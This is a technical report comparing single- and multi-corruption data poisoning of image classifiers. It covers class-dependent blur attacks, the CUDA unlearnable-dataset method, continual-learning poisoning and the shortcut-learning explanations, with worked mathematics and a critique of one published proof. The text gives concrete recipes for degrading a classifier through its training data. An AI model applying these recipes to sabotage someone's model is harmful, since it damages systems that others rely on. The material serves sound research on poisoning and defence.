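# Single-corruption and multi-corruption data poisoning of image classifiers

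## What are single-corruption and multi-corruption poisoning?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. An image classifier learns from labelled pictures, so anyone who can alter the pictures or labels before training can influence how it later handles new pictures. In the poisoning compared here, the attacker leaves the labels unchanged and degrades the pictures with a corruption, meaning an ordinary image transformation such as blur, noise or heavy JPEG compression. A single-corruption attack applies the same corruption to every altered picture. A multi-corruption attack applies different corruptions to different classes, for example blurring pictures of frogs and adding noise to pictures of trucks.

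Experiments have given conflicting results on which strategy does more damage. Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, corrupted one batch of data in a longer training sequence and concluded that one corruption hurts more than several. Sadasivan, Soltanolkotabi and Feizi (2023), in *CUDA*, altered a whole training set and found that a blur shared by all classes was almost harmless, while a separate blur for each class ruined the classifier. The two teams assumed different attackers and varied different things.

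### Kinds of data poisoning

Poisoning happens before or during training, whereas an evasion attack alters the input to a trained model. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than 100 papers on poisoning and sorts the attacks by goal.

An indiscriminate attack lowers the model's accuracy on clean test images, and the attacker does not care which ones are misclassified. Cinà and colleagues give the example of a classifier that separates stop signs from speed-limit signs, where the poisoned examples shift the boundary between the two classes until ordinary stop signs fall on the wrong side. In a targeted attack, the model misclassifies only a few chosen test images and handles the rest as usual. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner, to some training images and gives them a label of the attacker's choice. The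 model learns to associate the trigger with that label, and at test time it assigns the label to any image containing the trigger. The attacker therefore has to alter both the training data and the test image.

In security terms, indiscriminate poisoning violates availability, because the system stops being useful to its legitimate users. Targeted and backdoor poisoning violate integrity, because the system has a hidden fault but still works for nearly everyone. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) calls indiscriminate poisoning "untargeted", and the American standards institute NIST calls it "availability poisoning".

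Attacks also differ in what the attacker alters. Zhao and colleagues distinguish attacks that change only the labels, only the images, or both. Corruptions change only the images and leave the labels correct, since a blurred picture of a frog still shows a frog. The usual term for this is "clean-label" poisoning, but it has two senses. Cinà and colleagues reserve it for alterations too slight to see, whereas Zhao and colleagues require only that the labels stay unchanged. Pawlak and colleagues call their corrupted images clean-label, which is correct in the wider sense, although a strong blur is easy to see. Someone who checks such a dataset for wrong labels will find none, but may well notice a problem with the picture quality.

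The two teams studied the choice between one corruption and several in indiscriminate attacks with correct labels. This report does not discuss targeted or backdoor attacks further.

### The corruptions and their severity

Most of the corruptions come from a benchmark that Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built for a quite different purpose. They wanted to know how well a finished classifier copes with poor pictures of the sort that cameras and weather produce. They took the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and applied 15 types of corruption in four groups:

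| Group | Main types | Extra type |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | speckle |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness | spatter |
| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression | saturation |

Each type comes in five severities, from 1 (weakest) to 5, so the 15 main types give 75 corruptions. The four extra types were meant for tuning a model without using the 15 main types, which are kept for testing. One of the extra types is Gaussian blur, the corruption that matters most in the poisoning experiments. It replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, and the weights shrink with distance. Hendrycks and Dietterich also published a version for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes. Poisoning researchers have used the same transformations on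 CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes.

Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers using their benchmark to train on ordinary images and keep the corrupted ones for testing. A poisoner does the reverse, corrupting the training images and leaving the test images clean.

At severity 1 many corruptions are barely visible, and at severity 5 the object may disappear. *SwordBench* (2026), a later benchmark that draws on all 19 types, leaves out severity 5 for this reason. Different types of corruption can also vary in strength at the same severity level. Hendrycks and Dietterich point out that fog tends to hide an object more than a change of brightness does, and they correct for this by dividing each classifier's errors on a corruption by those of AlexNet, an older network, on the same corruption. So an attacker who replaces blur with a mixture of five corruptions at the same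 nominal severity may have changed the overall strength of the attack as well as its variety.

### Why an attacker would use ready-made corruptions

Blur is a crude instrument. Much of the poisoning literature computes its alterations instead, and Cinà and colleagues write the task as one optimisation problem nested in another:

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(\mathcal{V}, \mathcal{M}, \theta^\star) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^\star \in \arg\min_{\theta} \mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D} \cup \mathcal{D}_p^{\delta}, \mathcal{M}, \theta)$$

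In the right-hand part, the victim trains the model $\mathcal{M}$ on clean data $\mathcal{D}$ and poisoned data $\mathcal{D}_p^{\delta}$ to get the weights $\theta^\star$. In the left-hand part, the attacker chooses the alteration $\delta$ from a permitted set $\Delta$ to make those weights perform as badly as possible on clean validation images $\mathcal{V}$. To solve this problem, the attacker has to know or guess the model and the rest of its training data.

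Cinà and colleagues report that most attackers without access to the model train a stand-in model and use it to craft their alterations. This takes time, and the alterations may not work on the real model. Sadasivan and colleagues measured 22.6 hours for one such optimised method on CIFAR-10, compared with 10.8 seconds for their own randomly generated filters, which need no model.

Pawlak and colleagues chose benchmark corruptions for a similar reason. Their attacker sees neither the model nor the other data, and they argue that earlier methods need at least one of these. This is slightly overstated, since the attacker could still train a substitute model on the images they hold. But anyone can run the public code for the corruptions, so the results show what an attacker can do with very little skill, though they don't give an upper limit on the damage.

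### How many corruptions, and for which classes

Pawlak and colleagues define four attacks on a batch of classes. BASE applies one corruption to all of them. BAIT applies one corruption to half of them and leaves the others clean. MULTIBASE divides several corruptions among all the classes, and MULTIBAIT divides several among half. The table shows the four attacks on ten classes, with five corruptions for the MULTI versions. The last column shows Sadasivan and colleagues' method, which gives every class its own randomly generated blurring filter.

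| Class | BASE | BAIT | MULTIBASE | MULTIBAIT | One corruption per class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | blur | blur | blur | blur | filter 1 |
| 2 | blur | blur | blur | noise | filter 2 |
| 3 | blur | blur | noise | contrast | filter 3 |
| 4 | blur | blur | noise | pixelation | filter 4 |
| 5 | blur | blur | contrast | JPEG | filter 5 |
| 6 | blur | clean | contrast | clean | filter 6 |
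| 7 | blur | clean | pixelation | clean | filter 7 |
| 8 | blur | clean | pixelation | clean | filter 8 |
| 9 | blur | clean | JPEG | clean | filter 9 |
| 10 | blur | clean | JPEG | clean | filter 10 |

The order within the MULTI columns is arbitrary. Pawlak and colleagues write that the classes share the corruptions proportionally, but they do not specify which class gets which corruption.

BASE and MULTIBASE differ both in the number of corruptions and in whether the corruption depends on the class. BASE blurs every picture in the batch, so the blur can't be used to tell which of the ten classes a picture belongs to. Under MULTIBASE, a noisy picture must come from class 3 or class 4. A single corruption can also depend on the class if some classes stay clean. BAIT, like BASE, uses only blur, but its blurred pictures all come from classes 1 to 5 and its sharp ones from classes 6 to 10.

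An attacker could also give each picture one of five corruptions at random, whatever its class, so that the corruptions carry no information about the labels. None of the four attacks does this. Comparing BASE with MULTIBASE therefore changes both the number of corruptions and their dependence on the class. Comparing BAIT with MULTIBAIT is somewhat cleaner, since the corruptions in both depend on the class, though to different degrees.

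Pawlak and colleagues describe each attack with three parameters:

- *pcp*, the poisoned class percentage, is the share of the batch's classes that the attacker touches.
- *pn*, the number of poisons, is the number of different corruptions.
- *pp* is the percentage of images that the attacker corrupts within each poisoned class.

In their main experiments *pp* is 100, so no clean picture of a poisoned class remains in the batch. BASE and MULTIBASE have *pcp* = 100, while BAIT and MULTIBAIT have *pcp* = 50. BASE and BAIT use one corruption (*pn* = 1), which is Gaussian blur in the tables of results. MULTIBASE and MULTIBAIT use five (*pn* = 5), which are Gaussian blur, Gaussian noise, contrast, pixelation and JPEG compression. The three parameters don't specify severity or how corruptions are assigned to classes, so *pn* = 5 would describe both MULTIBASE and the random mixture.

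The parameters refer to the poisoned batch, so the altered share of the whole training set can be much smaller. If the batch holds 10 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, BASE alters 10% of all training images and BAIT alters 5%. Lowering *pp* to 80 reduces BAIT's share to 4%.

### Who the attacker is

The question of one corruption or several has come up in two settings, and the word "attacker" means something different in each.

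In one setting the attacker is a publisher who alters an entire dataset, often to protect it. Companies collect pictures from the web without asking, and Sadasivan and colleagues cite a firm that trained a commercial face-recognition system on more than three billion images gathered without consent. A publisher who wants to prevent this can release an unlearnable dataset, in which the pictures remain recognisable to people but a model trained on them performs badly on clean images. If $\tau_{\mathcal{D}}(\theta)$ is the clean test accuracy of a model trained on the original pictures, and $\tau_{\mathcal{D}}(\tilde{\theta})$ that of a model trained on the altered ones, the publisher wants

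$$\tau_{\mathcal{D}}(\tilde{\theta}) \ll \tau_{\mathcal{D}}(\theta).$$

This literature calls the publisher the attacker and the unauthorised trainer the defender. The publisher holds the full training set but does not know what model the trainer will use, and cannot change the pictures after release. Sadasivan and colleagues also assume that the publisher generates the filters from a secret key and deletes the clean originals, since a trainer who obtained clean and altered versions of the same pictures could work out how to undo the blur.

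In the other setting, the attacker is a supplier. A company keeps extending one classifier in stages, using data from several sources, and one supplier poisons the data it provides for a single stage. Pawlak and colleagues call this single-task poisoning. In their threat model, the supplier has complete control of the data for one stage, but it has no access to the model and doesn't know what data the other stages use or when the company will use its own. In ordinary training, a single supplier's images are a small share of the total, and many standard defences rely on this by assuming that only a small fraction of the data is bad. In staged training, however, one supplier may provide all the data the model is trained on for a while.

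Earlier attacks on staged training mostly assumed that the attacker had more access. *BrainWash* (Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues, 2024), for instance, needed no data from past stages but used the model's current parameters to compute noise that makes the model forget. Pawlak and colleagues describe their own threat model as the most constrained yet, but their comparison of earlier work lists one attack with equally little access, which Kang and colleagues published in 2023 against systems that generate artificial examples of old data. Pawlak and colleagues' attack is new more for its crude methods and the type of learning it targets than for how little access it requires.

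The two attackers also measure success differently. The publisher wants the model to fail on the classes in the altered dataset. The supplier described by Pawlak and colleagues cares little about damage to the poisoned classes and judges success by whether one poisoned stage harms the model's performance on the classes it learns before and after that stage.

### Continual learning

In continual learning, a model trains on a sequence of tasks, each with its own data, and carries its weights over from one task to the next, whereas in joint training it sees all classes mixed together. Pawlak and colleagues use the class-incremental version, in which every task adds new classes and the model must choose among all classes so far without being told which task an image came from. They split CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes each, and CIFAR-100 into one task of 50 classes followed by five tasks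 of 10 each. The task that the attacker corrupts is called the poisoned task, and it is usually the third on CIFAR-10 and the fourth on CIFAR-100.

The central difficulty is forgetting. Training on new classes changes weights that the old classes depended on, and without old pictures in the current data, training doesn't correct those changes. Researchers call the ability to keep old performance stability, and the ability to learn new classes plasticity. Increasing one tends to reduce the other. A model with frozen weights is perfectly stable but learns nothing, and Pawlak and colleagues observe that attackers can't poison it.

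One remedy is to store some old pictures, known as exemplars, and mix them into later training. In their main experiments, Pawlak and colleagues tested three exemplar-free methods, which store no pictures and rely on a penalty against forgetting.

Learning without Forgetting (LwF), which Li and Hoiem published in 2017, keeps a frozen copy of the model from before the new task. While the model trains on the new pictures, a distillation loss penalises differences between its outputs for the old classes on those pictures and the copy's.

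Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC; Kirkpatrick et al., 2017) estimates how important each weight was for earlier tasks. During later training, it penalises changes to each weight in proportion to that importance, so the model learns new classes mainly by changing weights that matter less for the old ones.

Learning without Memorizing (LwM), by Dhar and colleagues (2019), keeps the distillation loss of LwF and adds an attention loss, which penalises the model when the image regions it bases its decisions on shift away from those the frozen copy used.

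Even without poisoning, none of the three comes close to the accuracy of joint training. The figures below are the final clean test accuracies that Pawlak and colleagues measured in this setting, averaged over five runs.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Joint | 93.1% | 68.1% |
| LwF | 60.5% | 48.8% |
| LwM | 60.4% | 49.3% |
| EWC | 18.2% | 33.9% |

Guessing among ten classes would give 10% accuracy, so EWC has forgotten nearly everything on CIFAR-10 even without an attack. Its results under attack on that dataset therefore tell us little about poisoning. LwF and LwM have much more accuracy to lose. But LwM is built on LwF and scores almost the same, so agreement between them is weaker confirmation than agreement between two unrelated methods.

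## Why does it matter whether the corruption depends on the class?

A classifier learns whatever features in the training pictures help it predict the labels, even if they have nothing to do with the objects shown. Researchers call a feature a shortcut when it predicts the label in the training data but not in the pictures the classifier is later used on. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives a simple example of a network that sorts pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, each shape's position predicted its category, and the network learned to use position. It did very well on new pictures of the same kind, but dropped to random guessing when position no longer predicted category.

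A class-dependent corruption can work in the same way. BASE provides no such cue, so the network has to learn from what remains of the objects after blurring.

### How the shortcut forms

Take ten equally common classes and an attacker who blurs every picture in the first five, as in BAIT. At the start of training the network gives each class a probability of roughly 10%. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class $y$. Its gradient with respect to the score of class $k$ is

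$$p_k - \mathbf{1}[k = y],$$

where $p_k$ is the network's probability for class $k$, and the second term is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. Each update therefore raises the score of the correct class and lowers the others. Over many pictures, a feature that all blurred pictures share comes to raise the scores of classes 1 to 5 and lower those of classes 6 to 10. Blur changes every part of a picture in the same manner, so a network can detect it from small patches without recognising any object. Frogs differ in colour, pose and position, and usually take longer to learn.

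A network that detects the blur can raise its probability for the correct class from 10% to 20%, but it still has to tell the five blurred classes apart by what the pictures show. If the attacker instead gives each class its own filter, detecting the filter is enough to bring that probability close to 100%. The gradient is then close to zero, so training does little more to teach the network what a frog looks like.

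Clean test pictures lack the corruption that the network learned to use as a cue. Under BAIT, every sharp training picture came from classes 6 to 10, so the network learned to treat sharpness as evidence against the first five classes, and it misclassifies sharp frogs. Under an attack with one filter per class, the network was trained only on filtered pictures. The training data therefore don't determine how it will classify an unfiltered one, and its prediction probably depends on which filter's output the picture resembles.

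Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, found evidence for this mechanism in attacks that add faint noise to every picture. They labelled each picture's noise with the picture's class and trained simple models on the noise alone. Linear models reached between 91.5% and 100% training accuracy, compared with 49.9% on clean pictures. Yu and colleagues then generated random noise that a linear model could easily separate by class, without optimising it against any network. It did about as much damage as the optimised noise, which showed that an easily learned link between noise and label was enough to cause the damage. Sadasivan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for blur, since their network classified pictures by the filter that had blurred them.

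### Measuring the cue

Mutual information measures how far knowing the corruption $C$ reduces uncertainty about the label $Y$:

$$I(C;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid C).$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the entropy of the label, $-\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$, which is $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits for ten equally common classes. $H(Y \mid C)$ is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the corruption is known. A model that could see only the corruption could reduce its average loss from $H(Y)$ to $H(Y \mid C)$ at best. So $I(C;Y)$ is the largest reduction in average loss that a model can get from the corruption alone.

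If every picture of a class has the same corruption, the mutual information equals the entropy of the corruption, with "clean" counted as one of its values. For MULTIBAIT with five corruptions, half of the pictures are clean and each corruption covers a tenth, which gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 2 + 5 \times \tfrac{1}{10}\log_2 10 \approx 0.50 + 1.66 = 2.16 \text{ bits}.$$

The same calculation gives the following values for the other attacks, assuming a balanced task with ten classes. The last column is the accuracy a model could reach on the corrupted training data using only the corruption.

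| Attack | Information about the label | Left to learn from the objects | Accuracy from the corruption alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BASE | 0 bits | 3.32 bits | 10% |
| Five corruptions at random, whatever the class | 0 bits | 3.32 bits | 10% |
| BAIT | 1 bit | 2.32 bits | 20% |
| MULTIBAIT, five corruptions | 2.16 bits | 1.16 bits | 60% |
| MULTIBASE, five corruptions | 2.32 bits | 1 bit | 50% |
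| One corruption per class | 3.32 bits | 0 bits | 100% |

How much information the corruptions give about the class depends on how the attacker assigns them, not just on how many there are. One corruption gives 0 bits in BASE and 1 bit in BAIT, and five corruptions can give anything from 0 to 2.32 bits. MULTIBAIT gives slightly less information than MULTIBASE but allows a higher accuracy from the corruption alone, because each of its five corruptions identifies a single class. In a task with only two classes, like those that Pawlak and colleagues made from CIFAR-10, the label contains just 1 bit, so BAIT's blur is enough to identify the class.

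Leaving some pictures of a poisoned class clean weakens the cue disproportionately. If the attacker blurs only 80% of the pictures in BAIT's five classes, the information drops from 1 bit to 0.61, because a sharp picture could now come from any of the ten classes.

### A shared corruption among clean classes

The figure of 0 bits for BASE holds only when the poisoned classes train by themselves. Suppose that the ten blurred classes are part of CIFAR-100 and the network trains on all hundred classes together. One picture in ten then has the blur, and the information is

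$$0.1\log_2 10 + 0.9\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.9} \approx 0.33 + 0.14 = 0.47 \text{ bits}.$$

Blur now separates the ten poisoned classes from the ninety clean ones. The attack is class-dependent relative to the whole training set, even though the attacker applied the same blur to all ten classes and didn't need to know anything about the other ninety.

This cue lets the network rule out ten classes whenever a picture is sharp, although it hardly helps the network pick a class, since a model given only the corruption would be right 2% of the time. Every test picture is sharp. Pawlak and colleagues ran this experiment as a comparison for their continual-learning attacks. In joint training on CIFAR-100, blurring ten classes reduced clean test accuracy on those classes from 71.3% to 1.0%. Accuracy on the classes that would have come later in the continual-learning sequence was 67.1%, compared with 66.5%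 without the attack. On CIFAR-10, blurring two of the ten classes reduced accuracy on those two from 93.6% to 0.1%.

The blurred pictures evidently still contained enough to learn from. When LwF trained on the same ten blurred classes without clean classes beside them, its final accuracy on clean pictures of those classes was 45.5%, down from 61.7% without the attack. Joint training with BAIT fits the same explanation. The ten classes of the poisoned task averaged 36.0%, about half their usual accuracy, as expected if the five blurred classes collapsed and the five clean ones were unaffected.

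In joint training, a supplier who blurs everything it provides creates a shortcut by accident. In continual learning, the same batch contains a shortcut only if the training data at that moment also includes clean classes.

### A one-dimensional example

A toy problem shows how a class-dependent corruption changes the best possible rule. Each image is a single number, and the two classes are equally common. Within each class the numbers are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and the mean is −1 for the negative class and +1 for the positive class. The best rule on clean data predicts "positive" for any number above 0. Its accuracy is $\Phi(1)$, or 84.1%, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$.

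Suppose the corruption multiplies each number by 0.3. If the attacker applies it to both classes, the means move to −0.3 and +0.3 and both standard deviations shrink to 0.3. The two distributions still mirror each other, so the best boundary remains at 0. A classifier that learns this boundary from the corrupted data still classifies 84.1% of clean data correctly.

Now the attacker corrupts only the positive class. Positive training examples cluster tightly around 0.3, while negative ones are still spread widely around −1. The best rule predicts "positive" wherever the positive density is higher. Taking logarithms of the two densities turns this condition into

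$$-10.11x^2 + 8.67x + 2.41 > 0,$$

which holds for $x$ between about −0.22 and 1.08. Above 1.08 the rule predicts "negative", because the corrupted positive class hardly ever produces such large numbers and the widely spread negative class occasionally does.

This rule is 87.7% accurate on the corrupted data, which is higher than the clean classifier's accuracy on clean data. On clean data, the rule is only 61.0% accurate. It correctly classifies 80% of the negative class but only 42% of the positive class, because nearly half of the clean positive numbers are above 1.08. The attacker produced these results by applying a single corruption to only one class.

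Adding a second corruption doesn't necessarily make the attack stronger. If the attacker multiplies the positive class by 0.3 and the negative class by 0.5, the best rule predicts "positive" between about −0.09 and 1.59, and clean accuracy is 70.4%. The corruption still identifies the class completely, as it did when the negative class was clean, but the two classes now differ less in spread. If each number instead has an even chance of being multiplied by 0.3, whatever its class, the two distributions again mirror each other, so the best boundary returns to 0.

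| Positive class multiplied by | Negative class multiplied by | Information about the label | Clean accuracy of the best rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0 bits | 84.1% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 bits | 84.1% |
| 0.3 or 1 at random | 0.3 or 1 at random | 0 bits | 84.1% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 70.4% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 1 bit | 61.0% |

### The same effect in many dimensions

Sadasivan and colleagues analysed a version of this problem that is somewhat closer to images. A clean example is a vector of $d$ numbers, $x = y\mu + z$, where the label $y$ is +1 or −1, $\mu$ is a fixed vector that separates the classes, and $z$ is standard normal noise. The blurring filter for class $y$ adds $a_y$ times the sum of each number's two neighbours to that number, with $a_y$ between 0 and 0.5. This multiplies $x$ by a matrix $A_y$ that has 1 on the diagonal and $a_y$ on either side of it. After blurring, class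 $y$ has mean $yA_y\mu$ and covariance $A_y^2$.

Comparing the two normal densities, as in one dimension, gives the best rule on the blurred data. It predicts +1 when

$$x^\top A x + b^\top x + c > 0,$$

where

$$A = A_{-1}^{-2} - A_{1}^{-2}, \qquad b = 2\left(A_{-1}^{-1} + A_{1}^{-1}\right)\mu, \qquad c = 2\ln\frac{\det A_{-1}}{\det A_{1}}.$$

The quadratic term comes from the difference in covariance, and it vanishes only if the two filters are the same. The toy problem is the case $d = 1$ with the two matrices replaced by the numbers 0.3 and 1.

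Suppose that both classes have the same filter $M$. Then $A$ and $c$ are zero and the rule reduces to the sign of $\mu^\top M^{-1}x$, so the boundary is flat. To find its accuracy on clean data, substitute $x = y\mu + z$. The quantity $y\,\mu^\top M^{-1}x$ is normal with mean $\mu^\top M^{-1}\mu$ and standard deviation $\lVert M^{-1}\mu\rVert$, and the rule is right whenever it is positive. Clean accuracy is therefore

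$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu^\top M^{-1}\mu}{\lVert M^{-1}\mu\rVert}\right) \le \Phi(\lVert\mu\rVert).$$

The right-hand side is the accuracy of a classifier trained on clean data. The inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the two sides are equal only when $M$ stretches or shrinks $\mu$ without turning it.

A shared blur usually lowers accuracy somewhat, because the best rule on blurred data gives extra weight to the fine detail that the blur has weakened. In clean data, that detail and its noise are at full strength, so the extra weight is too much. The loss is small for a moderate blur. With $a = 0.3$, the filter multiplies every frequency by a factor between 0.4 and 1.6, and a standard inequality for such matrices then guarantees a clean accuracy of at least $\Phi(0.8\lVert\mu\rVert)$. If $\lVert\mu\rVert = 2$, clean accuracy is between 94.5% and 97.7%. As $a$ approaches 0.5, the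 filter nearly erases some frequencies and the guarantee disappears, so the model does not imply that every shared blur is harmless.

The result is very different if the same filter blurs only the positive class. In 100 dimensions, again with $\lVert\mu\rVert = 2$, clean accuracy is barely above 50% because the quadratic rule assigns nearly all clean positive examples to the negative class. For these examples, the left-hand side of the rule averages −57 or less, with a standard deviation of about 30. The class means contribute at most +16 to that average, whichever way $\mu$ points, while the difference in spread contributes about −73 because the rule adds up evidence from 100 directions. The spread therefore outweighs the signal that separates the clean classes, whereas in one dimension it was a modest extra clue.

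Sadasivan and colleagues also derived a general upper limit on clean accuracy, their Theorem 2, but its proof contains errors. It includes the length of a vector in the average of a term whose average is zero, though this mistake cancels out in the final formula. More seriously, a term in the bound on the tail of the distribution is negative when it should be positive. The published limit can't be correct, because it falls to 0% as the two filters become more alike, while the true accuracy approaches the shared-filter value derived above, which is always over 50%.

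Their theorem also includes a weaker claim, that for any filter on one class there is a filter for the other that lowers clean accuracy. This is true for a simpler reason. The flat boundary is the only optimal rule for clean data, and the quadratic rule can't coincide with it, so any two different filters lower accuracy. But a shared filter usually lowers accuracy too, so the strategies in this model differ in how much accuracy is lost. Sadasivan and colleagues also simulated the problem in 100 dimensions, using the quadratic rule directly, and found that clean accuracy tended to fall as the filters grew stronger. The errors in the proof don't affect those simulations.

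Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting and Corrupting Convolution-based Unlearnable Examples*, tested the role of class dependence in the same two-class model. They measured how similar the average blurring matrices of the two classes were and how much the matrices varied within a class, then changed each quantity while holding the other fixed. Clean accuracy rose when the two classes had more similar blurs and when pictures of the same class had more varied blurs. For multi-corruption attacks, the second finding means that variety helps the attacker only when it follows the class boundaries.

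### Which cues a network learns

Real networks are trained by gradient descent and limited by their architecture, so they may never learn the part of the optimal rule that does the damage. Suppose that, in the one-dimensional example, the attacker corrupts only the positive class, but the classifier can use only a single threshold. Its best threshold is −0.22, and it predicts "positive" for everything above. It is right 87.0% of the time on the corrupted data, 0.7 points less than the optimal rule, and 83.5% of the time on clean data, so the attack has barely affected it. The optimal rule's second cut-off, at 1.08, adds almost nothing to training accuracy but causes nearly all the harm.

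Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, observed a similar contrast in real classifiers. Their own attack, the strongest they tested, reduced the clean accuracy of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 from 94.5% to 10.0%, but that of a linear classifier only from 39.1% to 36.6%. They see this as a problem for Yu and colleagues' explanation, because if the noise worked simply as a linear shortcut, the linear classifier's accuracy should have dropped sharply too. They also note that the autoregressive noise used in one successful attack is harder to separate with a linear model than clean images are. These are good reasons to doubt that a shortcut has to be linear, but they don't rule out shortcuts that a deeper network can learn easily. Class-specific blur may well be one, since the useful cue in the Gaussian model is quadratic.

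Zhu and colleagues propose mutual information as an alternative explanation, but their quantity is different from the one in the table of attacks above. They estimate how much information a network's internal features for clean pictures share with its features for poisoned versions. Attacks that reduced this quantity more also tended to reduce accuracy more, with a rank correlation of 0.78. The quantity describes what happens inside a trained network and can't be calculated from the attacker's assignment of corruptions to classes.

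The number of bits in an assignment doesn't measure how easily a network learns the cue. *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2022) tested many kinds of faint noise on CIFAR-10, including several that gave every class its own random pattern. Distinct patterns for ten classes always carry 3.32 bits, yet the damage varied widely. Patterns made of four coloured blocks left the network with a final clean accuracy of 11.5%, while smooth patterns built from a 4-by-4 grid of low frequencies left it with 48.6%. To measure how fast the network learned each kind of noise, the researchers recorded when the training loss first dropped below 0.5. The sooner this happened, the lower the network's best clean accuracy at any point in training.

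Poisoning a single class also allows methods to be compared while the amount of information is held constant. When Zhu and colleagues altered one class of CIFAR-100 and left the other 99 clean, knowing whether a picture was altered gave only 0.08 bits of information about its label. Of the nine methods they tried, the most effective reduced accuracy on that class from 88% to 1%, while two others left it almost unchanged, at 86% and 90%. When they altered a single class of CIFAR-10 instead, all nine methods reduced accuracy on that class to 4% or less. They suggest that 1% of the data may be too little for the less reliable methods.

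The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simpler cues first when several are available. It also explains how researchers can find out which cue a trained network uses. They can build test images in which the cues disagree, label them separately according to each cue, and check which set of labels the network's predictions match.

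*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) used a design of this kind to train three types of network on data in which every cue predicted the label equally well. The networks still favoured some cues over others. On photographs of faces, they tended to use ethnicity first, then gender, then age. When the researchers left out the dominant cue, another took its place. In an earlier experiment, *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019), a network could use either a low-level pattern or a more abstract symbol, and relied on the pattern. The suggested reason is that networks learned the pattern in fewer passes through the data. When some of the patterns were false, the network began to use the symbols as well.

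These findings suggest a weakness of multi-corruption attacks that the bit counts don't capture. In MULTIBASE each picture has only one corruption, so blur and JPEG compression compete with the objects in the pictures, not with each other. If the network learns to detect blur quickly but light JPEG compression only slowly, it may learn the compressed classes from their content. Replacing a strong blur with five corruptions of uneven strength would then carry more information about the label, but the network may learn the cue more slowly. The experiments on cue preference used faces, symbols and simple shapes, so they can't show how a network would rank the benchmark corruptions.

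A network that relies on a shortcut may also learn other features. *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (2023) reports that networks can learn useful features even from datasets whose images were altered to prevent this. A network may therefore have learned useful features of the objects even if it classifies clean images poorly.

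## Which strategy works better when the whole training set is corrupted?

When an attacker corrupts every image in a training set, giving each class its own corruption damages the classifier far more than giving all classes the same one. The most direct evidence comes from Sadasivan and colleagues, who applied either the same blur to every class of CIFAR-10 or a different blur to each, and compared the resulting classifiers.

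### One filter for all classes, or one for each

For CIFAR-10, Sadasivan and colleagues replace each pixel with a weighted sum of the pixels in a 3-by-3 grid around it. They set one of the nine weights, chosen at random, to 1 and draw the other eight at random between 0 and a number $p_b$, the blur parameter. With $p_b = 0.3$, a filter might look like this:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.12 & 0.05 & 0.27 \\ 0.21 & 1 & 0.08 \\ 0.16 & 0.29 & 0.02 \end{pmatrix}$$

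These weights add up to 2.2, so in an evenly lit area the original pixel supplies 45% of the new value and its neighbours supply 55%. This split is typical for $p_b = 0.3$, because the eight smaller weights average 0.15 and add up to about 1.2. The filter also makes the picture brighter, so the program divides every value by the largest one in the filtered picture.

When $p_b$ is 0, the filter shifts the picture by at most a pixel. Larger values blur it more. Sadasivan and colleagues tried 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and found that class-specific filters ruined an ordinarily trained classifier at all three. They chose 0.3 because 0.5 blurred the pictures too visibly and one of the defences they tried worked against 0.1.

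A filter weakens the same spatial frequencies by the same proportion in every picture. For example, a filter with large weights to the left and right of the 1 smooths vertical edges more than horizontal ones. Such differences let a network tell the filters apart.

For the comparison, Sadasivan and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, on three versions of CIFAR-10.

| Training pictures | Clean test accuracy | Loss in percentage points |
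| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 94.66% | |
| One random filter for all classes | 90.47% | 4.19 |
| One random filter for each class | 18.48% | 76.18 |

All the filters had the same grid size and $p_b$, so the class-specific filters blurred the images about as much, on average, as the shared one did. Lost detail therefore can't account for the 72-point difference between the two attacks. The network trained with the shared filter could still learn nearly everything it needed from blurred images.

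The 90.47% seems to come from a single filter and a single run. In about 95% of draws, the eight smaller weights add up to between 0.7 and 1.7, so filters with these settings don't differ much in strength. Another random filter could lower accuracy somewhat more or less, but it probably wouldn't close a gap of 72 points. The small loss was found with moderate blur. A much stronger shared blur might close the gap, since it could destroy the detail that the network needs, as the Gaussian model also suggests.

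Like the comparison of BASE with MULTIBASE, this one lacks a control in which several corruptions are applied at random, regardless of class. The accuracy figures alone therefore don't rule out that the variety of blurs disrupted the network's training and that their link to the classes was incidental.

### What the trained network responds to

Sadasivan and colleagues also blurred the test pictures to find out what their networks had learned. Three networks trained on the class-specific version averaged 21.34% accuracy on clean test pictures. The average rose to 99.91% when each test picture was blurred with its own class's filter, and fell to 2.53% when each was blurred with the next class's filter (class 1 pictures with the class 2 filter, and so on).

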